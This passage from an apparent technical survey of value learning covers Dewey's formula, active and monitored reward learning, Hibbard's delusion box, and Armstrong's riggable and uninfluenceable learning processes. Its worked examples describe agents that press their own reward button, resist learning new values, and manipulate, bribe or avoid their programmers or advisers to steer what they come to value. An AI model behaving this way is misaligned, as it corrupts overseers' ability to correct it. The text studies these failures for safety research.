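$P_2$ depends on the complete history $h_m$ rather than the history so far. The agent judges each possible future by what it would know about its utility function at the end of that future, which is why evidence is useful to it.

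### Tea or coffee

Suppose a household helper assigns probability 0.5 to its task being to make tea and 0.5 to its being to make coffee. One candidate utility function gives 1 for serving tea, the other gives 1 for serving coffee, and both subtract 0.1 if the helper asks a question. The principal answers truthfully, and the evidence rule then puts all the probability on the drink the principal names.

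If the helper makes tea at once, its expected score is 0.5. If it asks first, there are two equally likely futures, and in each it learns which candidate is correct, serves the matching drink and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The helper therefore asks, although nobody programmed it to ask questions. More generally, if it gives tea a probability of $b$, acting at once is worth the larger of $b$ and $1-b$, so it asks whenever $b$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

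A helper that scored every future using its present probabilities would not ask. Its calculation would still use even odds after it heard the answer, so asking would appear to be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Two other designs could do the same job. One maximises a reward signal, which the principal sends by pressing a button when the right drink arrives. The other has a fixed utility function over histories, which its designer wrote on the guess that the principal wants tea. Suppose that the helper could also press the button itself, at a cost of 0.05 in effort. Each design then gives the options these expected scores:

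| Option | Reward maximiser | Fixed "tea" function | Value learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea at once | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then serve the drink named | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Press the button and serve nothing | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The reward maximiser presses the button, just as Everitt and Hutter's more capable chess program tampers with its sensor. This behaviour is Dewey's main objection to using reward. A helper with a fixed utility function has no reason to press the button, but it also has no reason to care about the principal's answer, so it makes the wrong drink half the time. The designer must therefore get the function right at the start, which is hard for tasks more complicated than making drinks.

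Mathematically, though, the last two columns describe the same kind of agent. The inner sum in the formula gives one number for each complete history, so we can call that number the history's utility:

$$\tilde u(h_m) = \sum_u P_2(u\mid h_m)\,u(h_m).$$

Armstrong and colleagues use this equivalence in their own analysis. A value learner is thus an agent with a single, fixed utility function over histories. Dewey also observes that every agent can be described this way. For instance, a utility function could assign 1 to all histories in which the agent does what it would in fact do and 0 to the rest. The recipe is useful in practice because it lets a designer specify a function that nobody could have written down directly, by describing where to look for it.

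### The unknown utility function as a hidden state

The formula sums over every possible future. With two actions and two observations at each step, there are more than $10^{30}$ fifty-step histories, so an agent can apply it literally only in tiny problems.

The standard way to shrink the problem is to treat it as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In such a process, the world is always in some state, the agent can't see the state directly, and each action changes the state and yields an observation that gives some information about it. The designer can make the value parameter θ part of the hidden state, as a component that never changes. The agent then doesn't need to remember its whole history. It only needs its current probabilities over hidden states, called its belief state, because two histories that lead to the same belief state call for the same plan. The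 helper's belief state is the single number $b$, and the value of its best plan is

$$V(b) = \max(b,\; 1-b,\; 0.9).$$

Boutilier, who named expected expected utility, used this formulation in 2002 for programs that make recommendations to a user. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The program's actions are questions, which take time and effort, and final recommendations. He planned the questions because many parts of a utility function don't affect the decision at hand, so a program that tried to learn all of it would ask needless questions. The standard solution methods don't work here because utility functions vary continuously, so he approximated the program's beliefs with mixtures of simpler distributions.

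A closely related formulation, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, adds the agent's beliefs about unknown quantities to the visible state of the world. The agent always knows its own beliefs, so the enlarged state is fully visible and ordinary planning methods apply. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) gives a familiar example, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between two biased coins and the hidden state is the coins' chances of winning. The mathematics is the same whether the unknown quantity is a fact about coins or about what is good.

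A helper that approximates by considering only whether the next question would raise its expected score can stop asking too soon. Suppose the principal mumbles, so that the helper hears the right drink only four times in five, with independent errors, and that each question lowers the score by 0.05. One answer raises the probability of the drink named to 0.8. A second answer naming the other drink would only bring the odds back to even, so one more question can't improve the helper's choice. A helper that looks one question ahead therefore stops, with an expected score of 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. It would do better to keep asking until one drink is two answers ahead. That takes about 2.9 questions on average and makes the helper right 94% of the time, for an expected score of 0.79.

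### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that face this trade-off at every step. The agent receives a reward each time it acts but sees it only if it incurs a query cost $c$, and it aims to maximise total reward minus total query costs. In a clinical trial, for example, each treatment has some effect on the patient, but measuring that effect may take an expensive test.

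The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among $K$ options with unknown average rewards. The agent observes a reward only if it queries, and each query carries a penalty. The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't query learns nothing and has less time left to use any information, so if a query wasn't worth the penalty before, it won't be worth it later. It is hard to know when to stop. If each reward is either 0 or 1, an exact solution over $n$ rounds has to consider on the order of $n^{2K}$ belief states. For one experiment with six options and 10,000 rounds, that is about $10^{48}$.

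A query cost also slows learning. Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best option grows as $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit problem, but as $n^{2/3}$ with a query cost. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 versus 10,000 over a million rounds. When two options are almost equally good, an agent that sees its rewards without querying loses very little by comparing them, whereas an agent that must query loses the full query cost each time, however small the difference it is trying to detect.

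Two popular methods, acting on optimistic estimates and acting on a random draw from the agent's beliefs, don't help the agent decide when seeing a reward is worth the query cost. Both choose only actions that might turn out to be best, and a query with a cost is never best in itself. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that avoids the short-sightedness of the mumbling example. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take to make the second-best option look as good as the best. It queries only if those queries together would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat every rival, but it handled different query costs better than the others did.

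When actions also change the agent's state, the value of querying a reward depends on which state the agent is in. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so the reward for being in that position cannot affect any choice, and the agent should never query it. In a corridor of ten states that forks only near the end, just the last two states are worth querying. In Early Fork, an environment from *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), the agent should query everywhere, because every reward is relevant to its first choice. Schulze and Evans treat the problem as a Bayes-adaptive process and approximate the solution by searching through a random sample of futures.

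The early experiments were small and had mixed results. Methods that estimated the value of each piece of information did well in the forked corridor but queried too much in a simple chain of states with a reward at the end. When the penalty for querying was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain, which Krueger and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior.

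More recent work tests how far an agent can reduce the number of questions it needs by choosing them well. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed about 958 randomly chosen questions to learn to predict a person's preferences with a 10% error rate, 563 if it picked the questions it expected to be most informative, and 413 with a method called boundary lookahead. Noisy answers raised all the counts but increased the relative advantage of choosing well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people teaching a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Their robot asks about the neglected aspects and tells the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, these questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked only a few, and in a user study the explanations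 also helped. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by selecting which examples are worth labelling during reinforcement learning.

These last results mostly measure how well the agent learns the utility function. The agents of Krueger and colleagues aim instead to act well, and a question can greatly improve an agent's estimate of the utility function without changing any of its actions.

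### Rewards that nobody can show

Sometimes the agent can't see its reward, whatever it does. Monitored Markov decision processes, which several researchers in Alberta introduced in 2024, cover such cases. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where a human supervisor gives the rewards. When the supervisor leaves, the rewards stop appearing, but the task doesn't change, because the supervisor would have given the same rewards if present. The agent must maximise the true reward, including the part it doesn't see, so the true reward plays the role of utility and what the agent sees is the reward signal.

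A "monitor" determines what the agent sees, and the agent can often influence it, for instance by pressing a button or moving to a place with sensors. Being monitored may reduce the agent's reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with monitoring switched off and collect a reward without seeing it. The agent can know this only if it has had monitoring on before.

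If the agent can eventually observe every reward, the problem is called solvable, and a suitable algorithm will find the best policy. If some rewards always stay hidden, there may be no policy that is best whatever those rewards are. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. Even if it goes left, it never observes which one is there. Under their worst-case rule, the agent assumes that any reward it can never observe is as low as possible, so it never goes left. A value learner would average over the possibilities instead. With payoffs borrowed from another of their environments (1 for the chest, 0.1 for the gold and −10 for the snake), it would go left only if it were at least 92% sure of the chest.

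A pessimistic agent won't explore, because it assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent tries only to observe rewards it has never seen. In the others, it follows the best policy for what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest. They prove an upper limit on the number of steps in which the agent does appreciably worse than the policy with the best worst-case result. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is twenty times higher for a monitor that works one time in twenty than for one that always works. The algorithm beat the best earlier method in 43 of 48 test environments and matched it in the other five. In one environment, telling the algorithm in advance how the monitor works reduced the number of steps it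 needed by 30%.

That algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, which is impossible in large problems. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) replaced the counts with neural networks and tested them on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can also ask for monitoring, but loses 0.2 per step for doing so. A robot that learned to predict rewards soon stopped asking and watered correctly, while one that treated every unseen reward as zero never stopped asking.

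They then monitored only the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot could observe would distinguish a room where the plants on the right need water from one where water harms them. The robot still watered the plants on the right just as well. When they put cacti on the right, the robot watered those at a similar rate, even though watering harms them. Both results occurred because the network treated similar things as having similar rewards, which was correct for the plants but not for the cacti.

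As a remedy, they trained 500 reward predictors and chose a policy for the cases in which the predictors gave the lowest rewards. In a test with unfamiliar kinds of plants, the original robot watered one kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored zone, though the figure varied widely between runs. The cautious policies cut this to about a fifth and went on watering the ordinary plants. This method works only where the predictions differ. If all 500 predictors had made the same error about a new plant, the lowest prediction would have been wrong too.

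### What counts as evidence about utility

A value learner's designer must first supply the candidate utility functions, a prior over them and an evidence rule. In practice, people often assemble the candidates by hand. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how we work out other people's values, compares 526 utility functions built from 17 yes-or-no settings, such as whether losses count differently from gains. The settings could combine in 131,072 ways, but even the full set would miss a motive that none of the settings describes. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* found a similar limit in simulations, where well-chosen questions could not make up for a class of reward models too simple to fit the truth. The prior can also exclude the right utility function, because no evidence can raise a candidate's probability from zero.

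The evidence rule is the strangest of the three because hypotheses about facts need nothing quite like it. A hypothesis about the environment predicts observations. If the helper thinks the kettle is broken, it expects cold water, so hot water counts against the hypothesis. A candidate utility function only assigns scores to histories. "Serving tea is worth 1" is compatible with hot or cold water and with a smiling or furious principal. Observations therefore cannot favour one candidate over another without an assumption connecting observations to utility functions, such as that people usually ask for the drink they want.

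The agent cannot learn this assumption from experience alone. Suppose the principal has said "tea" eight times in ten. The principal might want tea and misspeak 20% of the time, or want coffee and misspeak 80% of the time. Both explanations give the same probability to every possible sequence of answers, so more answers would not change their relative probabilities. Watching the principal's face doesn't help if the agent is equally unsure whether a smile means approval. Anyone would reject the second explanation because of what we already believe about people, and the designer has to put that belief into the agent. That belief is the correlation between facts and values that Bradley and List's defence of desire as belief had to exclude.

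Work on active and monitored learning also makes such an assumption, though it is easy to miss. Kazemipour and colleagues note that a monitor could in principle display any number, unrelated to the true reward. They assume that the monitor is truthful, so that it shows either the true reward or nothing. This is reasonable for a laboratory problem, but it means that the algorithms' guarantees depend on already having settled what counts as evidence about utility.

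A careless rule can also remove the value learner's advantage over the reward maximiser. Suppose the helper's rule treats any press of the button as proof that it served the right drink. It can then make tea, press the button itself for a penalty of 0.05 and expect a score of 0.95, which beats the 0.9 it gets by asking. *value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, observes that an agent of Dewey's type cannot deliberately raise the probability of a candidate as long as its probabilities are well behaved, but this rule breaks that condition. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces the danger to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn others.

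### Scoring a learned model of the world

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, from the same year as Dewey's paper, starts from a similar worry about agents that deceive themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations. They argued that several kinds of agent would use it, including any that maximise an observed reward.

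Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment, the most probable one given its history and a prior that favours short descriptions. It then scores the hidden states of the model, which here means a whole sequence of states $z$:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The designer cannot write $u_q$ in terms of the model's variables, because the model doesn't exist yet. Instead, the designer writes a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent has to find the parts of its learned model that match "John Smith" and "healthy".

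In one of his two worked examples, the agent watches a signal that can change only at every fourth step, when it takes a random new value. The agent scores 1 each time it predicts the signal correctly. By watching, it can be right in three steps out of four and has an even chance in the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to overwrite its observations, it loses track of the true signal and its average falls to 0.5. The score depends on the signal in the model, not on what the agent sees, so using the box only removes information the agent needs to predict the signal.

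Hibbard offers these as examples, not as a general proof, and he names a case in which the argument fails. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses nothing by deluding itself. Using only the most probable model also has a drawback. If a second model is almost as probable and identifies a different man as John Smith, the agent ignores it, whereas a value learner would give both men some weight.

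This proposal turns much of the uncertainty about value into uncertainty about facts. The words of the specification are fixed, and the agent has to find out what they refer to. But the designer still has to supply a rule for matching words to the model, and if nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), replaces the written specification with a survey. The agent's world model includes models of people. The agent asks each modelled person to rate their recent experience between 0 and 1, then averages the answers. The evidence rule now treats a modelled person's rating as the value of the experience to the real person. Hibbard notes that some people, such as young children, aren't competent to answer.

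### AIXI without rewards

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the most general agent in this literature. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and then maximises expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it models what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories. They cite the argument that an agent like AIXI would seek power, even at its makers' expense, whatever rewards its makers gave it, and they suggest that a utility function the user can specify may be safer.

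The change raises a question that rewards had hidden, which is how to interpret programs that stop making predictions after a while. AIXI considers some programs like this, and no algorithm can filter them out. Such a program might give the next observation a 40% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 1, leaving 20% unassigned. The missing 20% can be interpreted as the chance that the history ends there, which amounts to the agent's death. The designer must then decide what a life of that length is worth. Alternatively, the 20% can represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter assign it to the worst continuation using the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probabilities.

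When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives zero reward at every step, as death does. In other cases they can recommend different actions. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 on either reading. Always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3 if the missing probability is death. If it is ignorance, the risky policy is worth 4/3, because 1 is the lowest possible reward and the worst continuation still gives that much at every step. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming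 the worst. Their case for the second reading is partly technical. Under mild conditions, it guarantees that a program can approximate a policy's value ever more closely from below, which isn't always possible on the first reading.

For some utility functions, such an agent has no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and scores $1 - 1/t$ if it presses at step $t$ and 0 if it never presses. Pressing one step later always scores slightly more, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens late enough in a history can change its score only slightly. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because a history in which the agent never presses scores 0 but can be identical for the first million steps to one that scores almost 1.

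A value learner's averaged function $\tilde u$ is a utility function over histories, so the theorem applies to it. If the learner has no final step, continuity restricts both the evidence rule and the candidate utility functions. Evidence that arrives very late must barely change the score of the whole history. A rule that always let the principal reverse the verdict on everything the helper had done would not meet this condition, and the helper might then have no best way to act.

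## When the agent can influence what it learns to value

Half of every history consists of the agent's own actions, so an agent that learns its utility function from its history has some control over what it will come to value. This control is harmless when an action only reveals what the agent should value, as when the household helper asks which drink its principal wants, but it can do a lot of harm when the agent's actions also determine the answer, for example if it can choose the adviser who will name its goal.

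### Which beliefs should score a future

The helper asks its question because it scores each possible future by the beliefs it would hold at the end of that future. *Cake, or death!*, a blog post, shows that an agent that scores futures by its present beliefs may choose not to ask, even when asking carries no penalty. The agent in the post thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be correct. One gives 1 for each cake the agent bakes, and the other gives 1 for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is correct, and it will believe the answer.

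Suppose an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it scores every future by its present even odds on whether it should value cake or death. If it doesn't ask the programmer which is right, it will cause three deaths, because they have an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake has only 0.5. If it asks and the programmer says "cake", it will bake a cake, which it scores at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

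An agent that scores each future by its final beliefs reaches the opposite conclusion. If the programmer says "cake", the cake counts for 1, and if the programmer says "death", the three deaths count for 3. Asking has an expected value of 2, so the agent asks.

Dewey's formula uses final beliefs, because it weights each candidate utility function by its probability given the complete history. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warns that it is easy to make the mistake of using the probability given the evidence so far without noticing. An agent that uses current beliefs will generally resist changes to its values, because its later self will follow the new values and so satisfy the old ones poorly. The agent in the example would give up as much as half a unit to stop the programmer from answering, although it would be glad of the answer once it had heard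 it.

### An answer the agent can foresee

Using final beliefs is not enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking is worth 1, because the agent will hear "cake" and bake one. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the evidence rule responds only to answers the agent has received. The agent therefore avoids the programmer and causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 units to ask. Armstrong calls this behaviour motivated value selection.

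Good's theorem promised that free evidence never lowers expected utility. It fails here because the agent's numbers for the two functions don't behave like probabilities. The agent is sure that it would be certain of "cake" after asking, yet it gives "cake" only even odds now. If it treated "cake is correct" as an ordinary claim, it would be certain already. Armstrong proposes to require what he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate $u$ and every action $a$,

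$$E\big[P_{\text{later}}(u)\mid a\big] = P_{\text{now}}(u).$$

This is Goldstein's rule, applied to every action the agent could take. The agent can still learn a great deal. For example, asking may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, if the agent thinks both results are equally likely beforehand.

A reader of the *Cake, or death!* post suggested a different solution, in which each possible world specifies what would happen under each of the agent's options, including what the programmer would say if asked. An agent that can foresee the answer "cake" then knows that it is in a cake world, whether or not it asks. This removes the problem only if the designer writes the evidence rule in terms of what the programmer would say, rather than what the programmer has said.

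An agent with a motive to get a particular answer can do so in many ways. Armstrong mentions choosing whom to ask, waiting until the person is tired, and using ambiguous or leading questions. People also react differently to diverting a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of it, so an agent that generalises from examples could pick the one that leads to the answer it favours. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and answer its own question. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world with a hundred people called Harry, who would all say "cake", and one Gertrude, who would say "death". If the agent can produce deaths more easily than cakes, it has a reason to find Gertrude and ask her.

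### Claims that mix fact and value

Conservation of expected ethics can still leave an agent with a reason to avoid information that ties values to facts. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent can make three of one product or one of the other, but it won't learn whether cakes or deaths are the easy option until just before it acts. With even odds on the two utility functions, it plans to make whichever is easy, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the correct function rewards the hard option. It would then make one unit of the hard product and score 1, so it would rather not hear the message. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* adds that it would much prefer to have manipulated or murdered the speaker. Yet the message leaves the probability of each function at 0.5, because the agent still doesn't know which product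 is hard.

Armstrong's remedy is to require the same conservation given any fact $f$:

$$E\big[P_{\text{later}}(u\mid f)\mid a\big]=P_{\text{now}}(u\mid f).$$

An agent that meets this condition and foresees the message must already assign "death is correct" a probability of zero, conditional on deaths being easy. It then expects to score 1 whether or not it listens, so it has no reason to avoid the speaker.

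The problem arises only because the agent knows in advance what it will hear. If the source were equally likely to name the hard utility function or the easy one, listening would be worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for not listening. Hoping that its correct utility function is an easy one gives an agent no reason to avoid finding out.

Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and that a condition covering every fact may be too strong to be useful. Such an agent would learn about its own values only to make better decisions, so if it could not affect the world, it wouldn't care what they were. A designer could add a preference for learning, but this brings back some of the old behaviour. The agent might then avoid a person whose contrary opinion would make it less sure of what it had learned.

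### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues later turned these conditions into general definitions. What they call a learning process is an evidence rule applied to complete histories. Write $\rho(u\mid h_m)$ for the probability it gives to candidate $u$ after the complete history $h_m$. The process is unriggable if, from any history $h$, the expected final mixture of candidates,

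$$\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h,\pi)\sum_u\rho(u\mid h_m)\,u,$$

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is riggable. If there are two candidates, the agent in an unriggable process can do nothing that it expects, on average, to raise the probability of either one.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles which utility function is correct. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives the probability of each candidate in each environment μ, such that

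$$\rho(u\mid h_m)=\sum_\mu\eta(u\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m).$$

The agent then learns about utility only by using Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, because no policy can change the average of the agent's later beliefs about the environment. The expected mixture reduces to $\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h)\sum_u\eta(u\mid\mu)\,u$, which does not depend on π.

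The main example in the paper is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. The same evidence rule falls into a different class depending on what the child believes about the parents:

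| The child's beliefs | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

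If the parents agree, there is already a fact about which career is right, and asking either parent will reveal it. If the child knows that they will give different answers, it picks its career by choosing which parent to ask. It learns nothing by asking, since it already knew both answers.

The case where all four combinations are equally likely is less obvious. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. Suppose it were not, so that some rule η assigned a correct career to each environment. After the mother says "banker", the child is certain about banking but doesn't know what the father would have said. Banking must therefore be correct in both environments where the mother says "banker", including the one where the father would say "doctor". By the same reasoning, medicine must be correct in both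 environments where the father says "doctor". Both careers would then have to be correct in the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", which is impossible.

In a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with treatment effects in statistics. In an unriggable process, the agent's choice has no effect on average on what it learns to value, while in an uninfluenceable process it has no effect in any individual case. A process can be unriggable but still influenceable, just as a drug can have an average effect of zero while helping half its patients and harming the other half equally.

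### Even odds and a reversed lesson

An agent can seriously manipulate what it learns to value even when its average effect is zero. In a second example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If it plays white, its utility function gives 1 for a win by white, and if it plays black, its utility function gives 1 when white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two utility functions but leaves the sides as they are. Each function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after pressing the switch, the agent scores by losing, which is much easier than winning. The agent therefore presses the switch and loses on purpose.

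Here the agent changes which utility function goes with which side without changing the overall probabilities. Armstrong's earlier condition detects the change because, given that the coin lands heads and the agent plays white, pressing the switch moves the probability of "white should win" from 1 to 0.

An agent may also settle the question at random. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes agents that randomise their preferences as a substitute for learning when the real process is slow or incomplete. In the cake example, if the evidence rule accepted a coin toss as an answer, tossing would be worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, while acting on even odds is worth 1.5. Certainty helps the agent because a single goal is easier to pursue than a mixture, and the coin makes it as certain as the programmer would. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, a household robot can find out whether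 to cook or to wash by asking either an adult or an infant, and the infant answers at random. The robot asks the infant because the infant is closer.

An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns more. In the example with the parents, the process is unriggable only if "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* imagines that the agent finds a parent's diary. If the mother's diary makes her 80% likely to say "banker" while the father stays at 50%, the agent can raise the chance of banking by asking her. If the parents have agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary changes what the agent expects from both of them equally, so the agent can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. A designer who tests an evidence rule on an agent that knows little about its advisers could approve a rule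 that the agent can rig once it knows them better.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there are a set of environments, a prior and an uninfluenceable process that give the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected mixture after every history, so the agent behaves identically under both processes. The blog post gives an example in which a ghost with an opinion about careers possesses whichever parent the agent asks. The agent cannot change the ghost's opinion, which is a fact about the environment, and it would see the same answers with the same probabilities as when the parents answer independently.

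The theorem doesn't guarantee that the equivalent fact is anything the designer had in mind. The paper's construction keeps the four original environments but changes the candidate functions. When both parents say "banker", the correct function becomes one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. When they disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two. These functions average out to the right answer after every history, but they aren't what the child was trying to find out.

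### Worse by every candidate's standard

Riggable processes can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an available alternative under all of its candidate utility functions. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now lowers the score by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function.

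Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. If one policy is guaranteed to do better than another under every candidate, it also does better under any weighted average of them. When the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected weighted average, so the agent would have chosen the better one.

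In the other direction, a riggable process need not cause such a sacrifice with the candidates it actually has. But there is always some way of replacing the candidates, while leaving the evidence rule's structure alone, that produces one. For the child, these scores would do:

| Function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| The one that "banker" selects | 1 | 2 |
| The one that "doctor" selects | −1 | 0 |

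Asking the mother selects the upper function, which gives that action a score of 1, while asking the father selects the lower function, which gives a score of 0. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father scores one unit higher under either function. The proof constructs scores of this kind whenever two actions lead to different expected mixtures. The theorem covers every riggable process, so a designer can't rely on one to behave well with whatever candidates people later put into it.

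The candidate utility functions need a common zero point if the child can choose among them, but not if their probabilities are fixed. Adding 20 to every score of the original doctor function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it raises the value of asking the father from 1 to 21, so the child asks him instead. The agent's choices are unaffected by such arbitrary constants only if its policy cannot change the candidates' expected probabilities.

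### The same example on a grid

To test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find these policies, Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a four-by-three grid. A robot replaces the child, with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south, and reaching either ends the episode. Collecting the money is worth 10 under the banker function, and collecting the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. Each turn subtracts 0.1. The first parent the robot reaches determines its career, and until then the two functions are equally likely.

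They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up, using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how good each action is in each state. They compared the standard agent with one whose correct function is whatever the mother would say if asked, even if it never asks her. The "true" scores below also take the mother's answer as correct by stipulation, although nothing in the example makes her a better judge than the father.

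| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its own score | True score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
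| They agree, on either answer | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that the parents disagree, it makes a pointless detour. It already knows what the mother will say, but its evidence rule gives banking a probability of 1 only after she has said it. The trip takes five turns instead of one, and the agent loses 0.4 under either function, so this result doesn't depend on whose answer is correct.

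When both parents would say "doctor", the agent does not ask them, because asking would force it to settle for the stethoscope. If it stays uninformed, it can count the money at half its value, for a total of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, even though the money is worth nothing under the function that both parents would name. The cake-or-death agent that foresees its programmer's answer has the same problem.

When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It calculates its average score as 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object and loses 0.3 for travel, so its true average is 0.5 × 5.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. This gap depends entirely on the stipulation that the mother's answer is correct. If the father's were correct instead, the standard agent would average 5.2, and the agent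 that consults the mother would fall to 2.25.

One can work out all of these policies by hand, since the agent has only 36 possible states. The experiments show that a standard algorithm finds the manipulative policies without anyone programming it to look for them, but not how often opportunities for manipulation arise in larger problems.

### A fault in the process or in the agent?

An agent that rigs its learning process still maximises a consistent utility function over histories, the averaged function $\tilde u$ from Dewey's recipe. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this function alone whether the process behind it is riggable. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives an example in which the same incentive seems more acceptable. Suppose a medical system knows that an operation would help a patient but may operate only with consent.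 It has a reason to persuade the patient to consent, just as the cake-or-death agent has a reason to obtain a particular answer. Most people would accept some persuasion by a doctor. The difficulty, according to the post, is defining what counts as real consent and which means of persuasion are acceptable.

Whether rigging is a fault therefore depends on what the designer wanted the answer for. If the patient's consent makes the operation permissible, a "yes" that the system obtained by fair argument still counts. If the programmer's answer was supposed to report an already settled fact, an answer the agent arranged is worthless as evidence, even though it is valid under the evidence rule.

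### Correction while the agent is running

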